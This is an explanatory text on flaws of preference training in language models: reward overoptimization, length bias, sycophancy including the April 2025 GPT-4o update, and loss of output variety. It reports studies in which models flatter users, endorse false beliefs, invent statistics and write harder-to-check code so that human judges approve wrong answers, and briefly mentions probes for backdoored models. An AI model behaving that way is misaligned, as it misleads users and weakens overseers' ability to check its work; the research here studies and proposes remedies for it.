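The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. Two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how fast the improvement wears off. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but its $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.)

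For best-of-$N$, the KL divergence is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score is 0.99 at $N = 16$, peaks at 1.25 around $N = 1{,}400$, and falls to 1.16 at $N = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point better than a typical answer. Optimizing the score therefore still improves quality, but by only half as much as the score rises.

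Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the optimized answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length readers want.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the assistant's peak quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted choices barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A larger assistant gained less from the optimization because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

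A developer can also collect fresh comparisons on the improved model, retrain the reward model and continue. According to the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. The researchers did not test this prediction, which rests on simplifying assumptions. A developer still needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop, since the KL penalty did no better than stopping early.

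Later work found the same problem in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, which developers pay for most directly.

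Gao and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the experiment. Since the gold model was right by definition, they could measure only how badly a reward model copies the judge it was trained to imitate, not how often human judges choose an answer that merely looks like what they wanted.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied example of a feature that reward models overvalue. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so people have a reason to prefer it. But a model can also make an answer longer without adding anything useful.

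Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. One set came from people judging answers to general questions (WebGPT), one from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and one from a language model prompted to write good and bad replies (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from that of quality, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward improved within each group.

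They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. They then used language models to compare each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, which had been trained only on example answers.

| Comparisons | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
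|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, then 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203, then 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, then 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets.

A preference for length among the AI judges would not explain all of the results. On WebGPT, the model with the length-only reward wrote answers averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

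The longer answer was preferred only slightly more often in the comparisons, 56% to 63% of the time. The reward models exaggerated this pattern, and their scores for answers to the same request had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard to learn from, and in the ones the reward models learned easily, the longer answer was usually the preferred one.

The researchers tried many corrections, and none worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of them. A stronger KL penalty made the WebGPT answers shorter but lowered their win rate. Balancing the data, so that the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one, worked very well on Stack Exchange. The answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same balancing stopped the reward model from favoring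 longer answers, but the model was then right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization in the 2024 experiments with DPO-like methods, and may have made it worse. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it through some other feature that the reward model overvalues.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

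*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes the answer less accurate. It is harder to correct than excessive length because the human judgments themselves may be wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants could name John Donne as the author of "Song" when asked, but often went along with a user who credited the poem to Sylvia Plath.

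To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers took 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features alone. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

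Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers. The data therefore rewards both truthfulness and agreement, which is a problem when a truthful answer would contradict the user.

The researchers tested such cases with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful answer that corrected them. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This is partly a reasonable preference for explanation, because the bare corrections gave no details. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored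 lower 45% of the time.

The researchers had picked each falsehood as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these falsehoods were unusually persuasive. Human judges also usually chose the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges were not the users who held the false belief, and they couldn't look anything up.

One remedy is to change what labelers look for. InstructGPT's labeling instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness. Instructions could instead say that correcting a mistaken user is a way of helping. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with the reward model. They started its input with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Answers selected with this version were less sycophantic than those selected with the original.

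Instructions won't help labelers who share the user's misconception. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgments or giving labelers assistance. Combining judgments works only if most people are right. If five independent judges each have a 60% chance of choosing the true answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority chooses it only 32% of the time. On difficult questions, giving labelers better information therefore matters more than adding labelers.

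### When optimization increases agreement

A biased reward doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. In Sharma's experiments, reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, while best-of-$N$ selection with the same reward model reduced others. Shapira and colleagues used the closed-form solution to the RLHF objective to work out whether sycophancy should rise or fall.

Take a request from a user with a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model's answer agrees with them. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers, and $M_0$ its average over the answers that don't agree. The new probability of agreement is then

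$$p' = \frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}.$$

This is greater than $p$ exactly when $M_1 > M_0$. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here. In its notation the factor is $e^{\beta r}$, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization and more movement.)

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model can only agree or correct the user. It agrees 30% of the time, which has a reward of 1.5, and corrects the user 70% of the time, which has a reward of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards mean that 62% of labelers prefer the agreeing answer. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.3 \times e^{1.5} = 1.34$ and $0.7 \times e^{1} = 1.90$, so the probability of agreement rises to 41%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 54%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to 98%. A fairly small majority of labelers can thus produce a model that almost always agrees.

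With more than two answers, average rewards may wrongly predict whether training increases agreement. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% are charming enough to get 5. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, $M_1$ is 2.5 and $M_0$ is 2.7, so training slightly reduces agreement. With $\beta = 0.5$, $M_1$ is 221 and $M_0$ is 7.4, so agreement rises sharply. A developer who tests a lightly optimized model could therefore see sycophancy fall, then find that further training increases it.

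Shapira and colleagues also note that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief. But a low initial rate of agreement offers little protection under strong optimization. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the reward difference in the Sydney example would multiply the odds of agreement by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Even if the reference model agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the ideal solution would almost always agree.

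The researchers then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ selection produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so its answers may differ from those it would normally write, and the 30% to 40% is a rough guide to ordinary use.

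Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{M_1}{M_0}\right\}.$$

In the Sydney example, this is 0.5, equal to the agreeing answer's advantage in reward, and the probability of agreement stays at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF solution of all the policies that don't increase agreement, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the training was meant to achieve.

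The penalty does not reduce the original 30%. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not test it in training. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that can detect when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

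### Sycophancy before training on comparisons

If human preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should appear mostly during training on comparisons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training.

They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The Perez test measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. ELEPHANT measures sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

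| Test | Model | Base | Example answers | Comparisons | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
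| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases came earlier, when the models learned from example answers, and appeared in the tests of opinions and personal advice. The largest increase after that, from 81.8% to 93.5% for Olmo 3 on the Perez test, came in a stage that followed training on comparisons and included verifiable rewards. This is surprising because such rewards depend on correct answers rather than approval.

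These scores show that sycophancy is still common in recent small open models. A high score isn't always a fault, since validating someone's feelings can be the right response, though it is rarely right to abandon a correct medical answer. The results may not apply to the largest commercial assistants.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version after post-training began. This partly conflicts with Yang's tests, in which base models dropped correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions did. The difference may come from the measurements, since base models often produce incoherent replies and Yao's team separately measured how firmly a model held its answer.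 Both studies still found sycophancy in models that had trained only on example answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because Ai2 built at least Olmo 3's comparisons without asking people to judge the answers. We can therefore learn little from the result about training on ordinary users' approval. The result also doesn't contradict Shapira's theory, which predicts an increase on some requests and a decrease on others. But it does mean that developers need to look for example answers that flatter the user or accept false premises, as well as correct the reward.

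### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of sycophancy driven by user approval is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version praised users' ideas too readily and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

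The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

Adding a useful signal, such as thumbs ratings, to the reward can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main reward scores the honest answer 1 point higher, and the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the honest answer leads by $(1-w) - 3w = 1 - 4w$. The honest answer still scores higher when $w$ is 20%, but the flattering one does when $w$ is 30%.

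Thumbs ratings also differ from most labelers' comparisons because the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this leads to more sycophancy than using independent labelers, since a user with a false belief will naturally favor answers consistent with it. They did not test the conjecture, but the GPT-4o episode fits it.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could easily share the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway because of the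 positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a first explanation on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025), and a longer one on May 2.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavior problems block a release even when a model's measured results are good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said volunteers would sometimes try a model before its release. These accounts come from OpenAI, which called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It did not publish experiments that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

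OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A user who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing money on it, so a later rating could contain information that an instant one lacks. But later ratings are slow to collect, many users will never give one, and the plan may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Users can also stay satisfied for years with an assistant that flatters them. For some requests, a developer could instead check the outcome directly, for example whether suggested code is still running a month later.

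### More convincing without being more correct

Even judges with no stake in an answer can approve it by mistake, and training then makes such answers more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people check a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model for this task or a general one built from votes in a chatbot arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

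The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments. In the table, every column of figures except the first gives percentages before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
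| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9, then 58.5 | 41.0, then 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8, then 48.2 | 46.7, then 70.2 |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3, then 45.7 | 29.6, then 47.9 |

The judges approved of more answers although the models hardly became more accurate. Once the models had been trained with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

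The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model might argue for one option and then for the other, which exposed the mistake. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

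The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so judges had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the judge's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem probably came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

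The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, tight time limits and tasks that were hard for the judges from the start. The programming result also depends on a reward that stood in for human judgment, although that reward matched the judges about as well as they matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Judges could only decide whether an answer was correct, and more detailed feedback might have been harder to exploit. The effect could be much larger or smaller for an expert with an afternoon to check one answer.

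Other researchers had used a probe to detect, almost perfectly, when a model was writing flawed code that it had been trained to produce in response to a hidden signal. The probe worked by examining the model's internal state. The same kind of probe did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. These models may not have had any internal sign of deception, since nobody had deliberately trained them to deceive.

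The more direct remedy is to help the judges. A second model can point out errors in an answer, write harder tests for a program or break a long task into parts that a person can check. Two models can also debate the answer in front of a judge. Helping judges fits the Skywork result, where annotators who could search for facts and run code produced much more useful comparisons. But a model that writes critiques can learn to be persuasive instead of right. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A good test would count how many convincing wrong answers people still accept with the model's help.

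## Loss of variety

Labelers judge answers one at a time or in pairs, so their choices don't reveal whether a model gives everyone the same answer. For example, a joke about coffee may deserve its high score but be useless to someone who has already heard it.

### Matching text and maximizing a score

Suppose writers who complete "Time is a ..." choose "river" 40% of the time, "thief" and "weaver" 20% each, and "fire" and "train" 10% each. A next-token predictor does best by matching these shares, which means spreading its probability over all five words.

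Training for the highest reward instead favors the top-scoring answer, even with a KL penalty and a tiny lead. If the river scores 1.1 and the other four score 1.0, the ideal solution with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 raises the river's share from 40% to 99%, although only 52.5% of labelers would prefer it to any one of the others.

One simple measure of variety is the *effective number* of ideas. If a share $p_i$ of the answers uses idea $i$, it is

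$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Five equally common ideas give exactly 5. The table applies the formula to two invented sets of ten answers.

| | River | Thief | Weaver | Fire | Train | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| varied set | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| narrow set | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

To use this measure, someone has to decide which answers share an idea. Many researchers instead use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then average the similarity over all pairs of answers. This is automatic, but answers with different ideas also look similar if they share a topic or style.

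### Summaries before and after RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with training on example answers alone. They trained LLaMA 7B on the Reddit posts and comparisons from Stiennon's experiment, then tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. For general requests, they tested existing models on two unfamiliar sets. Requests in the harder set had several parts, such as listing the items in a first-aid kit and explaining why each one matters. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

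The RLHF models did better than the models trained only on examples, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their performance also dropped much less on the multi-step requests, but on news articles both kinds of model dropped by about the same amount. Their ranking on news is also less certain than GPT-4's verdicts suggest. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the other model's 8% of the time, but human labelers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

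To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They also compared summaries of different posts. The table gives their results for a 6.7-billion-parameter model from another family, OPT. Higher scores mean more variety.

| What varies | Same post, examples only | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, examples only | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words and phrases | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
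| meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed most of the variety among summaries of the same post. Summaries of different posts stayed as varied as before, except with LLaMA and the smaller OPT models, where they usually became a little more alike. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the variety of responses to general requests, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

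A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied. In the ideal solution, the opposite should happen, because a very large $\beta$ leaves the model the same as its reference. So at least some of the loss of variety must come from how PPO trains a real network, not from the objective.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Kirk's comparison starts after the first stage of fine-tuning, so it can't show how much variety that stage removes. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base Llama 3.1 model with four tuned versions, three made with the Tülu 3 recipe and one made by Meta.

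When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. When asked for ten such numbers in a row, the tuned models most often gave ten different numbers. Truly random sequences have no repeats only about 0.15% of the time, and typically have three, as the base model's sequences did.

The researchers then had the models play rock paper scissors and a game of hide and seek against a program that had access to each model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

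| Training | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, example answers only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, through DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's recipe | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Training on example answers accounts for more than half of the full Tülu recipe's decline in hide and seek, so training on comparisons can't be the only cause. The same predictability matters to someone who asks a model for ideas. It matters less in games and for random numbers, because few people will meet an opponent who can read a model's probabilities, and anyone who needs a random number can run a one-line program.

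The researchers collected five four-line poems on each of four topics from each of three 70-billion-parameter models, then asked people which poems were more original, which were more pleasant, and which they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but the most pleasant on none, and its poems ranked below the middle in preference, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. People's preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on preferences would favor pleasant poems and do little for original ones.

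### Similar answers from different companies

Different models also tend to give similar answers, which limits the variety people can get by asking several of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users, sampling 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same meaning. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

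These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two independent answers should be. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs don't share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paired answers to the same request that express different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this comparison doesn't account for all of the similarity, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

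The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers from 25 models seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. At least for this request, they dispute the description of two groups more than the lack of variety. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

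Jiang and colleagues don't know why different companies' models agree, but they suggest shared data and training on text from other models as possible causes. Fine-tuning could also contribute if labelers everywhere have similar tastes.

### A preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers favor familiar wording even when it makes an answer no better. They write the reward as

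$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the request. The base model serves as the reference model, and its probability for an answer stands in for how typical the answer is. The number $\alpha$ measures how much labelers care about this. Substituting the reward into the ideal solution gives

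$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises their probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which makes the most common answer even more common. Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

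| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| $\beta = 1$, so $\gamma = 1.5$ | 58% | 27% | 15% | 2.6 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, so $\gamma = 6$ | 95% | 4% | 0.4% | 1.2 |

This fits the preference for 7, which began as a slight tendency in the base model. To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, in which both answers were rated equally correct. People still rated the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65 (±0.07), depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

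The evidence for some preference of this kind is good, but the preference may not be a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and ordinary wording is often clearer. The estimates come from the average probability per token and a rating scale, so a developer can't use them directly in the formula for $\gamma$. The formula also doesn't explain Kirk's finding about the KL penalty, since a larger $\beta$ should bring $\gamma$ closer to 1 and preserve more variety.

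### Asking for several answers at once

A tuned model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. A proposed remedy, *verbalized sampling*, is to ask in a single prompt for five jokes and their probabilities. The most typical reply to that request is a list of different jokes, so the preference for typical replies reduces variety less.

The table shows variety scores from *Verbalized Sampling*, averaged over models, on a scale of 0 to 100. Human ratings follow in brackets, on a scale of 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

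| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

For jokes, asking for five produced almost all of the gain in variety. For poems and stories, people noticed most of the gain only when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The quality of the poems stayed about the same on average, although it fell somewhat for smaller models. In creative writing, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

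Asking a model to give probabilities with its answers doesn't always help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a prompt that asks for all possible answers with one that also asks for probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92.4% to 93.8%.

Changing the sampling settings seems less effective than changing the prompt. A higher *temperature* flattens the token probabilities, which makes nonsense more likely along with good alternatives. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with a rule that drops unlikely tokens, but 61.2% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

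### When less variety is better

When a question has one right answer, the user wants less variety. A base model that sometimes names Lyon as the capital of France has more variety than a model that always names Paris. The loss of variety Kirk found in summaries is also mostly harmless to someone who needs only one summary of a post.

A fair measure would therefore count only acceptable answers. In the earlier example with four replies to the question about France, the ideal RLHF solution with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the effective number of replies from the reference model's 2.8 to 2.2. All of the lost variety comes from the quiz questions and "Lyon". Among the two correct replies, the effective number rises from 1.6 to 2.0, because the friendly sentence was rare in the reference model.

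This can't explain everything, because the tuned models favored 7 even though every number from 0 to 10 is an acceptable random number. Narrowing can do harm even in mathematics, where there are often several ways to reach the one correct answer. Some base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts, probably because the base models tried more methods.

### Training that keeps variety

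Loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the same training method affected variety differently across branches of Olmo 3, depending on the data used in earlier stages. Preventing the Think models from writing out their reasoning lowered quality without restoring variety, so the narrowing was evidently in the weights, not just the format.

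Some methods for preserving variety change the comparisons used in training. According to *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), Wang and colleagues added varied paraphrases to the data for DPO in 2025, and Lanchantin and colleagues built comparisons that favor more varied answers. The paper's own method merges the tuned model with its base model. It needs no further training, and the developer can choose how much quality to give up for variety.

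Other work changes reinforcement learning, where a loss of variety can stop training. If all the sampled solutions to a problem are versions of the same one, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to draw several different correct solutions from a model on demand, which kept the model's attempts varied during training on mathematics and code.

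Adding variety lowers quality more when a request has few good answers. If a model can produce three jokes that people rate 7, 7 and 4, alternating between the first two keeps the average at 7, but using all three equally lowers it to 6. A method for adding variety that doesn't seem to reduce quality on story prompts may therefore reduce it a lot on medical questions.

Variety can also improve quality when one model writes training data for another. In *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the results. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests. After fine-tuning, it averaged 34.5% when GPT-4.1 wrote the problems one at a time, 42.1% when it wrote five at once, and 45.5% when the researchers also asked it for probabilities.
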